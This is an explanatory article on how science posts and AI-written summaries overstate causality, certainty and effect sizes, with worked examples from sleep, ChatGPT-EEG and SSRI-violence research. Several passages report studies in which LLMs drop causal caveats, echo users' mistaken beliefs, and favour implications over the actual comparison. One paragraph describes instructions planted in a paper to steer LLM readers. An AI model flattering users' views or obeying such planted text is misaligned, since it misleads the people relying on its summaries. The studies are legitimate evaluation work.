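If 40 of 100 treated patients recover and 40 of 100 untreated patients do too, the contingency is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, and the correct rating for the treatment's effectiveness is 0 out of 100. The contingency in the invented sleep study is also 0, because the assault rate was 4% both for women who slept badly and for those who didn't.

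GPT-4o-Mini gave a median rating of 75.7 and never gave the correct answer, which was 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's median was 50, and it answered correctly 4.6% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro's median was 45, and it answered correctly 20.5% of the time. The models rated made-up medicines no lower than real ones, so they weren't just relying on what they knew about paracetamol.

These results are poor, but they are weak evidence about current chatbots. All three models date from 2024, and the researchers didn't ask them to reason step by step. The models may also have avoided the ends of the scale, and the researchers had no directly comparable human scores. The task differs from writing a post about a real correlation, because it contained no correlation to misread.

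Headlines are closer to social media posts. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same three models would write causal headlines for correlational findings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so least often. A 2024 version of the contingency paper compares one model's rate of 17.5% with the 22% that an earlier study found for press releases written by people. The rates come from different texts, so they are weak evidence that the model was more careful than press officers.

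The abstract also affected the headlines, at least for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the abstract contained cues that the finding was correlational, 85.7% of the model's headlines were correlational, compared with 71.7% when it contained causal cues. An exaggerated abstract can therefore lead even a fairly careful model to produce an exaggerated headline.

More recent models can identify a weak causal inference, but their answers often don't mention the weakness. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six business scenarios in which a correlation had other possible explanations. In one, firms that adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs but also differed from other firms in size and industry. Each model received each scenario ten times with each of two prompts, which produced 480 responses. One prompt told the model to examine the data "academically and logically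 from the perspective of causal relationships", and the other asked for management advice in a form suitable for a meeting.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored each response from 0 to 3. A response needed at least a 2 to pass, which required naming a specific problem such as a confounder or reverse causation. A vague "please consider carefully" scored 1. In a second experiment, Okumura asked for the advice again and followed it with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

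| Model | Passed when examining the data | Passed when giving advice | Passed after the follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Almost all the advice responses that passed came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a proposal or a way to explain the benefits, and only 1 of 200 responses passed.

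The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an advisory setting, because the academic prompt also told the models to think about causes. It better supports the claim that models will give this warning when a user asks about causality and will usually omit it otherwise. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, similarly attributes much of the failure to how models answer under pressure rather than to missing knowledge. Okumura's scores also come from one of the tested models, and the human check covered only 50 responses, all from that model. Still, a request for a "short and catchy" post gives a chatbot no more reason to mention confounders than a manager's request for a proposal does.

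According to Silicon Canals, Isch and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and three versions of GPT (4.1, 5.1 and 5.4) each summarize 100 articles using four prompts. When the researchers asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, or for the real-world significance of the study, every model's summaries contained unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. When they asked for caution, such claims appeared at an average rate of 5.0%, although GPT-4.1 didn't improve. They found no evidence that giving a model the full paper instead of the abstract made a difference.

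This is the most useful result for AI-assisted posts, because people usually want a post to use plain language and explain real-world significance. The user's own opinion may matter too. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* found more causal headlines when the prompt included a user's mistaken causal belief, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* page reports that LLM summaries can shift with a user's attitudes. A clinician who thinks that bad sleep causes violence might therefore get a post that repeats the claim.

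### What readers take from the wording

According to the replication of Sumner's study, Adams and colleagues (2017) found that people did not consistently distinguish "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase", which researchers had treated as separate levels of causal claim. Adams and colleagues then reanalysed the original press releases, ignoring any change among those three levels. This necessarily lowered the exaggeration rate, but the strong association between releases and news remained. A later trial of press releases, *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore grouped claims as either strongly causal or cautious.

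If readers treat those phrases alike, they could be reading all of them cautiously or inferring a cause from all of them. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found evidence that readers infer a cause. When a sentence associated X with an increased risk of Y, participants took X to be the cause. When it said only "X is associated with Y", they inferred that Y causes X. So "poor sleep is associated with an increased risk of assault", which most researchers would consider safe, can still suggest that poor sleep causes assault.

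An experiment on Tylenol and autism shows how hard such beliefs are to measure. In 2025 a KFF poll asked Americans about a claim that taking Tylenol in pregnancy "increases the risk" of autism, and many news reports described those who agreed as believing that it causes autism. Downs, Otten and Anglin (2026), in *Endorsement of Increased-Risk Claims About Tylenol and Autism*, randomly assigned 1,957 US adults to one of three versions of the claim: "increases risk", "causes" or "a mere link". According to Busch (2026), in *Correlation or causation?*, the researchers expected the most agreement with "a mere link" and the least with "causes".

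Among people without a college degree, the wording made almost no difference, with 23.9% agreeing with "increases risk" and 24.4% with "causes". Among those with a degree, the figures were 21.0% and 13.0%. The evidence that the education groups differed is fairly weak (p = 0.031), and the study could have missed a difference between the wordings of less than 9 or 10 percentage points among people without a degree. About 90% of participants had heard the claim before. Many had probably made up their minds about Tylenol and would have given the same answer to any wording, so the experiment may underestimate how much wording matters on an unfamiliar topic.

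Telling readers about the study design helps less than one might hope. Isch and colleagues gave each of 1,105 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree one of 28 real abstracts. Some read the original, with its causal language. Others read a version in purely correlational language, or the original with a note that the study was cross-sectional and couldn't establish a cause on its own. A fourth group saw the note plus feedback, labelled as coming from AI, that pointed out the problems. Everyone then wrote a summary in their own words. (A fifth group answered questions about their beliefs before and after reading.) The researchers also gave the four versions to GPT-4.1. Silicon Canals reports how many summaries were causal:

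| Version of the abstract | Summaries by people | Summaries by GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Correlational wording | 49.6% | 89.8% |
| Original with note | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original with note and AI feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |

For people, changing the wording reduced causal claims the most, and the note alone did not produce a statistically significant drop. For GPT-4.1, the note worked far better than changing the wording. The model made a causal claim about nine times in ten even when the abstract contained none. The researchers warn against using these results to rank people against machines. Still, given the note's effect on GPT-4.1, a writer who pastes an abstract into a chatbot should also paste in a sentence about what the study's design can't show, and then check the verbs in the draft for causal claims.

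When the researchers asked directly whether the study provided causal evidence, participants who had read the note agreed less strongly, though on average they still agreed. They seem to have understood the warning but not applied it when they wrote. The researchers also asked indirectly, by asking whether changing the supposed cause would change the outcome. The note, the feedback and the rewrite each made no detectable difference to those answers. Many participants may have answered this question from what they already believed, since reading an abstract barely shifted the fifth group's beliefs.

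Of these measures, the summaries are closest to what happens on social media, where readers repeat findings in their own words. Half of the people who read an abstract carefully worded to describe only a correlation still wrote a causal summary, and all of them had been to university. A writer who describes a correlation accurately can still expect some readers to repeat it as a causal claim.

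## Casual wording that sounds certain

Suppose the writer of the sleep post drops the causal verb and changes it to "Sleep and violence are definitely linked." The causal claim has gone, but the new post still distorts the study, because it sounds surer than the data allow. Certainty and causality are separate, and a writer can get one right and the other wrong:

| Claim | Tentative | Certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
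| Correlation | Sleep and violence may be linked. | Sleep and violence are definitely linked. |
| Cause | Sleep might cause violence. | Bad sleep makes people violent. |

In the invented study, even the correlation is uncertain. If sleep had nothing to do with assault in patients like these, chance alone would produce a gap at least as big as 60 against 40 about 4% of the time. The word "definitely" leaves out that uncertainty. "Sleep might cause violence" sounds suitably unsure, but it makes a claim about a cause, which this study couldn't establish.

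*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of certainty. Epistemic certainty is how well the evidence supports a claim, linguistic certainty is how strongly the writer words it, and social certainty is how far other researchers accept it. A post can mislead by wording a claim more strongly than the evidence supports, or by implying that researchers agree when they don't.

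### Small phrases and missing hedges

Linguists call words such as "clearly" and "prove" boosters. Careful writers usually notice them, but informal phrases are easier to miss. "Turns out" implies that a question has been settled. "Science says" makes one team's result sound like the view of a whole field. Readers expect the gist after "basically" and tend to assume that anything left out was minor. A fact-checker would find nothing false in these phrases because they don't add any facts.

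Hedges are easy to cut because the sentence is still grammatical without them. Someone shortening "These results suggest that poor sleep may be associated with assault in this sample" could write "Poor sleep is associated with assault." That takes the sentence from 14 words to six, and nearly everything removed is a hedge.

Some of those hedges were unnecessary. "Suggest" and "may" express much the same doubt, so one of them could be cut. The counts need no hedge, since 60 of the poor sleepers and 40 of the others did report an assault. The result becomes less certain when someone applies it to people outside the study. "In a study of 2,000 young adults with depression, poor sleepers reported more assaults" is accurate without a "may" and short enough for a post.

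The past tense in that sentence also limits the claim to the patients in the study, whereas "poor sleepers commit more assaults" would apply to poor sleepers everywhere. LLMs often switch to the present tense when they summarise papers. Wührl and colleagues found that people often made findings sound more certain even before AI help was common.

### Are abstracts surer than the rest of the paper?

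When a writer pastes an abstract into a chatbot, the chatbot can carry over the authors' doubts only if the abstract includes them. LLMs that search for papers themselves have the same problem, because paywalls and copyright often keep them from the full text.

Thelwall tested whether abstracts make stronger claims than other sections. He gave GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, the full text of each article from a set drawn from eight journals, all published by the open-access publisher MDPI. The model identified the main result and rated how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). About 14,000 articles had scores for all three sections.

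In six of the eight journals, including *Healthcare*, the claim was weakest in the discussion. It was strongest in the abstract in *Healthcare* and in the conclusions in some of the others. In the other two journals, which cover the humanities and social science, the claim was about equally strong in every section. Mental health and violence research falls partly in medicine and partly in social science, so it isn't obvious which pattern would apply to a given paper.

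Thelwall reasonably did not compare the ratings with human ones, because the question was how an LLM reads the sections. But the model had the whole article when it rated the abstract, and it never wrote a summary. The experiment therefore shows that an LLM can rate the abstract as more confident than the discussion, but not that a post written from the abstract alone would be more confident than one written from the full paper. Isch and colleagues made that comparison for causal claims and found no evidence of a difference.

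Someone writing a post can easily paste a paper's discussion, including any limitations section, into the chatbot along with the abstract. The discussion is the most likely place to find a "may" that the abstract leaves out.

### Is scientific writing losing its hedges?

If LLMs also edit the abstracts, hedges could disappear before anyone drafts a post. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, looked for changes in the wording of 638,937 preprints, which are papers that researchers release before peer review. They used abstracts from medRxiv, a server for medical preprints, and from three fields on arXiv, a larger server: artificial intelligence, quantitative biology and statistics. For each feature of the writing, such as the frequency of hedging words, they fitted a line to the monthly averages and let it bend in November 2022, when ChatGPT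 came out:

y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I + β₃T + error

Here y is the monthly average and t is the month number. I is 0 before November 2022 and 1 afterwards, so β₂ captures any sudden jump. T counts the months since then, so β₃ is the change in slope. The researchers converted β₃ to a yearly figure and divided it by the feature's standard deviation before ChatGPT, a measure of how much the feature had normally varied.

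| Abstracts | Change in the yearly trend in hedging |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence | −1.31 |
| Statistics | −0.98 |
| Quantitative biology | −0.56 |
| Medicine (medRxiv) | +0.81 |

These are changes in trend, so a negative number doesn't by itself mean that hedging fell. If hedging had been rising by 1 standard deviation a year, a change of −0.56 would still leave it rising by 0.44 a year. But Hubarava and Ineichen describe hedging as declining in the three arXiv fields and increasing in medRxiv. The trend in words expressing certainty turned upwards in statistics and medicine, with no clear change in the other two fields. They conclude that their results "do not support a universal shift toward greater assertiveness".

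They also warn that their design can't attribute any of these changes to LLMs, because machine translation, editorial policies and fashions in writing could have contributed. November 2022 fit the data better than earlier dates in 19 of 20 checks, which makes a link with LLMs more plausible but doesn't rule out another change around then. Another limitation is that they counted words from fixed lists, so a "may" in a background sentence would count the same as one attached to the main finding.

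The medRxiv result is the most relevant to health posts, and it does not support the idea that LLMs have been removing hedges from medical abstracts. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the data begin in June 2019 and most of the "before" period was therefore the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical preprints may have expressed doubt in unusual ways.

### The reception of "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

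In June 2025, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues released a preprint, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. The study drew worldwide coverage, including from CNN, Nature and The New Yorker, according to MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage*. In the experiment, 54 adults wrote short essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used Google and 18 used no tools. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

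Participants wore electrode caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, the statistical coupling between signals at different electrodes. Connectivity was strongest in people who used no tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

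The connectivity result is hard to interpret. Kosmyna explained in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, and that it might reflect deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or being overwhelmed. She also said the study couldn't address whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think in the long term.

Many posts expressed no such doubts. Gülen (2025), in *ChatGPT users showed brain slowdowns, study says*, describes a post in which Evolving AI, an account with three million followers, announced "the first brain scan study of ChatGPT users", called the results "terrifying" and included images that didn't come from the study. The newsletter writer todatabeyond used nearly the same wording in the headline *MIT just Published the First Brain Scan Study of ChatGPT Users* and added that AI is "making us cognitively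 bankrupt". The hosts of the podcast Normal Curves read out a parenting website's headline that ChatGPT is making students "lazier, unoriginal, and soulless". Two English teachers had used "soulless" to describe the essays, but the headline applied it to the students.

Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, asked people not to use a list of words and phrases:

- "stupid", "dumb" and "brain rot"
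- "harm", "damage", "brain damage" and "impact negatively"
- "passivity", "trimming" and "LLMs make you stop thinking"
- "brain scans" and "terrifying findings"

The list seems to have grown along with the coverage. The FAQ's main answer didn't yet include "passivity" or "trimming" when Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted it on 21 June. Several of the terms are wrong in different ways. "Brain damage" is an injury that nobody looked for, "brain scans" suggests pictures of the brain rather than voltages from the scalp, and "terrifying" is a reaction rather than a result. A list like this helps catch the worst posts, but a writer could avoid every term on it and still post "Turns out ChatGPT switches your brain off."

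The researchers contributed to the problem by writing in their abstract that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". A chatbot that repeated this would be faithful to its source. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt "consistently". In some frequency bands, the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the Google group. In the first session, the people without tools were the least satisfied with their essays. The Google group was also as good at quoting their own essays as the people without tools, which fits poorly with the idea that relying on a tool builds up "cognitive debt".

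The sample was small for such a strong word. With 18 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two group averages extends about two-thirds of a standard deviation either way. For comparison, someone who measured the heights of two groups of 18 men would know the difference between the averages only to within about 5 centimetres. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. (Many researchers would settle for 80%, which takes fewer.)

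They also found that the paper contradicts itself. In the results, people who switched from ChatGPT to no tools quoted their essays more accurately than people who switched the other way, but the discussion section gives the reverse. Two people could therefore paste different pages into a chatbot and get posts that make opposite claims, even if each post accurately reflects the page it came from.

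Kosmyna's wording in interviews was sometimes less cautious than the FAQ's. In *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills*, written for TIME, Chow (2025) quotes her saying that "developing brains are at the highest risk". The study had no data on children, because its participants were 18 to 39.

### Did AI summaries invent the model version?

TIME also reported that several social media users had run the paper through LLMs and posted the summaries. It originally wrote that the paper didn't specify which version of ChatGPT participants had used, and that AI summaries had filled in GPT-4o. Readers could take this as an example of an LLM inventing a detail.

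The claim was wrong. In a correction dated 23 June 2025, TIME withdrew the paragraph and explained that the paper mentioned GPT-4o in one place because of a typo by its authors. Scientific American and The Decoder's *ChatGPT might be draining your brain, MIT warns* also name GPT-4o. An LLM that put GPT-4o in its summary was therefore repeating what the researchers had written, even if it was a typo. Anyone who still shares the story as a case of AI fabrication is stating a false claim as fact.

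The evidence that people used LLMs to summarise the paper is stronger than the evidence that the summaries were bad. Kosmyna and Hauptmann say that "lots of media and people" did so. Gülen reports that Kosmyna put the share at around 90% of media coverage but doesn't explain how she could know this, so the figure is best treated as an impression. Kosmyna had also planted instructions in the paper, including one telling LLMs to "only read this table below". These instructions may have caused some poor summaries, which makes the paper an unusual test of how chatbots handle ordinary research.

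A short post could have been accurate: "In a small preprint, people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed weaker EEG connectivity while writing than people who used no tools. It's not clear what that means for learning." The past tense, the word "small" and the second sentence make it accurate, not the absence of banned words.

### Do hedges cost trust or attention?

That post is less exciting than one that says "terrifying", and a writer might worry that readers will trust it less or scroll past it. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a conceptual paper on AI errors, suggests that an authoritative style may invite trust. If so, readers could trust overconfident posts more than they should.

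*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure on its own, while others also read a numerical range or a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. When a study provides a range, quoting it may therefore be better than repeating "may".

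Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, found that the effects depend on the kind of uncertainty. News of disagreement among experts often had negative effects, whereas error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Sounding certain also carries a risk if the finding doesn't hold up. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 UK adults a mock government announcement about COVID-19 vaccines, worded with or without certainty, and then told them that the vaccines worked less well against new variants. Trust fell more among those who had read the certain version. A post that sounds certain about one small study carries a similar risk, since later research may well contradict it.

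In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (2021), Schneider, Freeman and colleagues found that people trusted information less when they learned that the evidence behind it was low quality. Some loss of trust is appropriate, because a reader who learns how uncertain the sleep result is and trusts it less has understood it better.

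None of these experiments measured whether someone scrolling through a feed would stop to read a hedged post. The closest evidence comes from the press release studies by Sumner's group, which didn't find that exaggerated releases got more news coverage. But journalists choose stories for a living, and social media users may respond differently to a word like "terrifying".

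## Missing effect sizes

A post can use the right verb and keep its hedges but still leave out the size of the effect. "Poor sleep may be linked to a higher risk of assault" is a fair description of the invented sleep study, in which 60 of 1,000 poor sleepers and 40 of 1,000 others reported an assault. The sentence would be just as fair if 41 or 900 of the poor sleepers had reported one. Readers who want to know whether to worry need the size of the difference, the risk it is measured against (the baseline) and the period it covers. In the sleep study, the baseline is 4% over one year.

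Even when a post includes numbers, their wording affects how serious the result sounds. "50% higher risk" and "20 more people per 1,000" both describe the sleep study. It is also accurate to say that poor sleepers were 2% less likely to get through the year without assaulting anyone, which sounds almost harmless. The 2% comes from comparing the 940 of every 1,000 poor sleepers who reported no assault with the 960 of every 1,000 other people who reported none.

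### Four faults

When posts misrepresent the size of an effect, they usually give no number, give a relative number without its baseline, present statistical significance as importance, or treat an odds ratio as a risk ratio.

Adjectives don't make up for a missing number in a post, because two writers can describe the same increase as "slight" and "sharp." A reader who sees neither word has to guess how large the increase was.

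A relative number without a baseline looks more informative than it is. The table shows the same relative risk of 1.5 at four baselines. (The last column matters for odds ratios, below.)

| Risk among others | Risk among poor sleepers | Extra people affected | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 in 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 1.50 |
| 4 in 100 | 6 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 1.53 |
| 40 in 100 | 60 in 100 | 20 in 100 | 2.25 |
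| 60 in 100 | 90 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 6.00 |

"50% higher risk" is true of every row, but the number of extra people affected is 15,000 times larger in the last row than in the first.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that big less than 5% of the time. Significance doesn't measure the size of an effect. The sleep study's result just qualifies, at about 4%, but it would not with 200 patients and the same percentages. With two million patients, a difference between 4.1% and 4.0% would be highly significant, although it amounts to one extra person per 1,000. In everyday English "significant" means "large", so a post that announces "a significant increase in violence" will mislead many readers even if the paper used the word correctly.

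Some papers report an odds ratio instead of a relative risk, which is also called a risk ratio. The odds are the number of people who had the outcome divided by the number who didn't. For the sleep study:

odds ratio = (60 / 940) ÷ (40 / 960) ≈ 1.53

A writer who turned this into "53% higher risk" would be only slightly wrong. The error grows as the outcome becomes more common, because

odds ratio = relative risk × (1 − baseline risk) / (1 − risk in the other group)

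If the outcome is rare, both terms in brackets are close to 1, so they nearly cancel out. As a rule of thumb, the two ratios are similar when fewer than about 10% of each group have the outcome.

*Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* (Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues, 2025) examined 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about tests such as full-body MRI scans, and found that a promotional tone was common, appearing in 84% of them. Accounts with a financial interest had an odds ratio of 6.34 for that tone. The paper's totals and odds ratio imply that their posts were about 1.4 times as likely to be promotional, because the only whole numbers that fit are 617 of 668 posts with a financial interest (92%) and 206 of 314 without (66%). A social media post that gave only the odds ratio could easily misreport it as "six times as likely".

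### Antidepressants and violent crime in Sweden

*Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Violent Crime* (Molero, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 2015) illustrates how much a short post can leave out. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) are widely used antidepressants such as fluoxetine (Prozac). The researchers used national registers to find the 856,493 people in Sweden who were prescribed an SSRI between 2006 and 2009, and looked up their convictions for violent crime.

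They made two comparisons and expressed each as a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which something happens over time. For a rare outcome, it is close to a relative risk. The first compared people taking SSRIs with people who weren't. After adjusting for age and sex, they found a hazard ratio of 2.66, a 166% higher rate among people taking SSRIs. But people who take antidepressants differ from others in many ways, most obviously in having depression or anxiety.

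The researchers therefore put more weight on comparing each person's time on SSRIs with the same person's time off them. Genes, childhood and anything else that stayed constant during the four years can't explain a difference between the two. The hazard ratio fell to 1.19 in this comparison, so much of the original gap probably came from differences between people rather than from the drugs.

| Age | Hazard ratio, on SSRIs compared with off (95% confidence interval) | Share with a violent crime conviction in four years |
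| --- | --- | --- |
| 15–24 | 1.43 (1.19–1.73) | 3.0% |
| 25–34 | 1.20 (0.95–1.52) | 1.6% |
| 35–44 | 1.06 (0.83–1.35) | 1.2% |
| 45 and over | 1.07 (0.84–1.35) | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1.19 (1.08–1.32) | 1.0% |

(The rows by age leave out people who had only one prescription.)

The last column, which the paper calls "absolute risk", is the share of people with an SSRI prescription who had a conviction, whether they committed the crime on or off the drug. It is easy to misread as the risk that the drugs add. That added risk can be estimated roughly by assuming that people aged 15 to 24 spent half of the four years on an SSRI. If 3.0% of them had a conviction overall and the rate was 1.43 times as high on the drug, the figures would be about 2.5% for four years off it and 3.5% for four years on it, or around 10 more people per 1,000. The same method gives about 2 more per 1,000 for all ages together.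 These increases would be effects of the drugs only if the drugs caused the whole difference in conviction rates.

Among people aged 15 to 24, the hazard ratio was higher for women (1.75) than for men (1.40), but the absolute increase was larger for men. In this age group, 6.6% of men and 1.2% of women had a conviction, so the rough method gives about 22 extra men with a conviction per 1,000 men and 7 extra women per 1,000 women. A post that gave only the ratios would suggest that young women were the main concern.

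Molero and colleagues state that their result for young people can't be interpreted causally. Comparing each person's periods on and off SSRIs doesn't account for anything that changes over time, and people may start an SSRI just as their symptoms or drinking get worse. Among those aged 15 to 24, emergency treatment for alcohol problems was about twice as common during periods on SSRIs. The increase in violent crime also appeared only at low doses, whereas a harmful drug would usually do more harm at high doses. The researchers suggest that low doses may have left symptoms partly untreated.

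They also ran the same analysis on diuretics, which treat high blood pressure, and found a 20% lower rate of violent crime while people took them. The researchers conclude that the general effects of being in treatment would, if anything, have hidden part of the association with SSRIs. The result could also mean that the method can produce a difference of about 20% for a drug with no plausible effect on violence, which is a reason not to make much of the overall 19%.

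The post "Antidepressants linked to violence" has no causal verb, and a fact-checker might well approve it. But readers can't learn from it whether the rate was 19% or 166% higher, that 99% of people with an SSRI prescription had no violent conviction in four years, or that the evidence was strongest for people under 25. "Antidepressants" is too broad, because one of them, mirtazapine, was associated with a 29% lower rate. "Violence" is vague, since the convictions included unlawful threats and harassment as well as assault and homicide. These figures also can't show how much of a country's violence is due to mental illness.

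An accurate post could still be short: "In Sweden, people aged 15 to 24 had about 40% more violent crime convictions while on SSRI antidepressants than while off them. About 3 in 100 had such a conviction over four years. The study can't show whether the drugs were the cause."

The University of Oxford's press release gave both the hazard ratio and the 1.0%, although it described the four-year study as lasting three years. A post on the blogging site Steemit has the headline *SSRIs linked to 45% increase in violent crime* among adolescents and young adults. The 45% does come from a version of the analysis, one that adjusted for other psychiatric drugs, and the post says that the study can't establish a cause. But it never mentions the 3%, and some readers could take the headline to mean that violent crime in that age group rose by almost half.

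### When "not significant" becomes "no risk"

The results by age also show how people misuse significance. For ages 25 to 34 the hazard ratio was 1.20 (a 20% higher rate), slightly above the 1.19 for everyone. Only the result for everyone was significant, because the smaller group had fewer crimes and so a wider interval. A 5% higher rate of arrest for non-violent crime was highly significant (p < 0.001) because there were more than 85,000 arrests. A writer who reported only significant results would therefore include this 5% increase but omit the 20% increase for ages 25 to 34.

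The researchers reported finding no association for people aged 25 and over. A chatbot could easily shorten this to "SSRIs are safe for adults over 25", but for ages 25 to 34 the interval includes increases of up to 52%. The gap between the estimates for the two youngest groups is also small enough to be due to chance.

A later study of the same Swedish registers, which followed 785,337 people until 2013, found a different result for that age group. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news site, the within-person hazard ratio was 1.35 for ages 25 to 34 and 1.26 overall. The two studies share several years of data, so the later one isn't independent confirmation. Still, it shows that reading "not significant" as "no risk" would have been unwise.

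The Hospitalist opened its article by reporting "an overall 2.7% increased risk" of violent crime while people took SSRIs. Later in the same article, it correctly gave 2.7% as the share of the whole cohort who committed a violent crime, on or off the drugs. The relative increase was 26%, almost ten times larger. The 2.7% can't be the absolute increase either, because it includes every offender. Checking only that the number appeared in the source would not have caught the error.

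Results also differ between groups of patients. *Associations between antidepressants and risk of suicidal behavior and violent crimes* (Herttua, Scola and colleagues, 2025) used a similar within-person design for Danes with personality disorders. Their rate of suspected violent crime was almost the same on antidepressants as off them, with a ratio of 0.98 and a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.09. This interval is more informative than "no significant association" because it makes a large increase or decrease unlikely for this group as a whole.

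### How often news and posts include numbers

News reports often left out effect sizes before chatbots were common. Oxman, Larun and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of information in news media reports*, combined 18 earlier audits of news about treatments and other health interventions. They estimate that 53% of reports quantified the effect and 17% gave it in absolute terms. Nearly all (97%) mentioned a benefit, but only 40% mentioned possible harms. The audits' results varied widely, so the confidence interval for the 17% runs from 4% to 49%. The review's last search was in 2019, so it is a reasonable baseline for human writing but not a guide to current news.

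The balance was worse in the posts that Nickel and colleagues examined. Benefits appeared in 87.1% of them and harms in 14.7%. Only 6.1% mentioned overdiagnosis, which means finding a condition that would never have caused trouble. The researchers didn't record whether posts gave numbers, but they found that only 6.4% cited explicit scientific evidence, such as the findings of a specific study. A post that quoted a study's effect size would presumably have counted, so the share that did so was probably no higher than about 6.4%.

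Most of these posts promoted a test rather than reported research, and 68% of the accounts had a financial interest in it, so the results may not apply to clinicians or universities that post about a paper. No one seems to have counted how often such posts include an effect size.

Writers can give the public absolute risks when they set out to. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 decision aids, which help patients choose between treatments. Of the 160 that gave risks as numbers, 157 used absolute risks and 2 used relative risks. Decision aids have far more room than a post, but "6 in 100 instead of 4 in 100" would fit in almost any post.

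### Do LLMs keep the numbers?

*Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (Yun, 2024) tested whether seven LLMs could find the right numbers in trial reports. The models did poorly when the outcome was complex or the result had to be inferred, but they are now well out of date.

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test whether an LLM keeps numerical results when it writes for the public. The most direct test is *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 200 clinical trials, with separate versions of 150 to 200 words for patients, clinicians and insurers. One person rated 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six measures. Accuracy of numerical results averaged 2.29, the second-lowest score. The lowest was 1.55, for claims that went beyond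 the trial data.

A score of 2 meant a minor problem that wouldn't materially mislead anyone, so an average of 2.29 doesn't suggest that most summaries had badly wrong numbers. But the average is only a rough guide, because there was one rater and no human-written summaries for comparison. It also measures only whether the numbers given were right, so it doesn't show how often important ones were left out.

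*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to that question. The researchers scored from 1 to 5 how much priority LLMs gave each kind of information when summarising randomised trials, and asked people how much priority each kind deserved.

| Information | Priority in LLM summaries | Priority according to LLMs when asked | Priority according to people |
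| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results of the treatment group compared with the control group | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Implications and recommendations | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

When asked, the models rated the comparison as more important than the implications, but their summaries gave more weight to the implications. An effect size is a comparison between groups, so a model that summarizes this way would tend to cut it before the advice. There were only a few human raters, and the models are from early 2025 or before, but the pattern resembles Okumura's finding that models often leave out a causal warning they can give when asked. An LLM can also replace a number with a generic statement such as "SSRIs increase violence", so that the omission isn't obvious.

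Spin, or wording that makes a result look better than it is, can sway an LLM's judgement of how well a treatment worked. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) gave LLMs pairs of trial abstracts, one with spin and one without. The models' ratings of the results differed more between the two versions than human experts' ratings had in an earlier study. A model that relies on the wording may call an effect "dramatic" when the numbers in the same abstract are modest.

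Chatbots are also unreliable at turning words into numbers. In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker asked four chatbots what terms such as "rare" and "common" mean for a medical risk (*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, 2025). The share of answers with no number ranged from 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 94% for ChatGPT-4o. When the researchers insisted on a number, the chatbots' averages for "common" ranged from 16.5% to 65.5%, whereas European guidance on side effects uses the word for 1% to 10%. If a source gives only the word, a writer should look up the actual figure instead of asking a chatbot for it.

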